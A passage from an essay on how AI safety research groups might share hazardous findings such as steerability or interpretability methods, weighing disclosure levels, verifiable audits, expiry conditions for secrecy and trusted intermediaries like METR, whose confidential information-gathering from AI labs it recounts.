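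The drawbacks are that outsiders have to take the results on trust, and that news that something works encourages others to look for it. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding which findings are too hazardous to release. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on audits whose results outsiders can verify. If such audits worked well enough, a developer could prove a claim about a model without sharing the method behind it.

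A restriction can also expire when a stated event occurs. The group might agree to publish once someone outside releases an equivalent method, or when good tests for censorship exist, with a final date in case neither happens. In the illustration, once censors have the first method, h falls to zero while good users outside still lose $30 million a year, so each further month of secrecy does harm. The members should choose the event before they share anything, and somebody else should decide whether it has happened, because the members may by then have grown used to the advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research* asks for better ways to tell justified withholding from hoarding, and a written expiry condition would help do this.

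A trusted intermediary could hold the method instead. Guest and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes might pass sensitive findings to people working on safeguards. But giving a steerability method to a government body would be risky, because governments are among those likely to misuse it. An independent organisation such as METR would avoid that problem, but its experience shows that confidentiality has drawbacks.

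For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the Planned Obsolescence essay, every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all the material. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. In a related exercise, a single METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with his own manager.

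An intermediary would be most useful for sharing an interpretability tool. It could adapt the tool to each member's model, run it and report the findings without showing anyone how to build the tool. Each member would have to give the intermediary access to the internals of an unreleased model, which is a lot to ask, though there is precedent for it. To share a training method, the intermediary would have to train each member's model itself or hand over the instructions.
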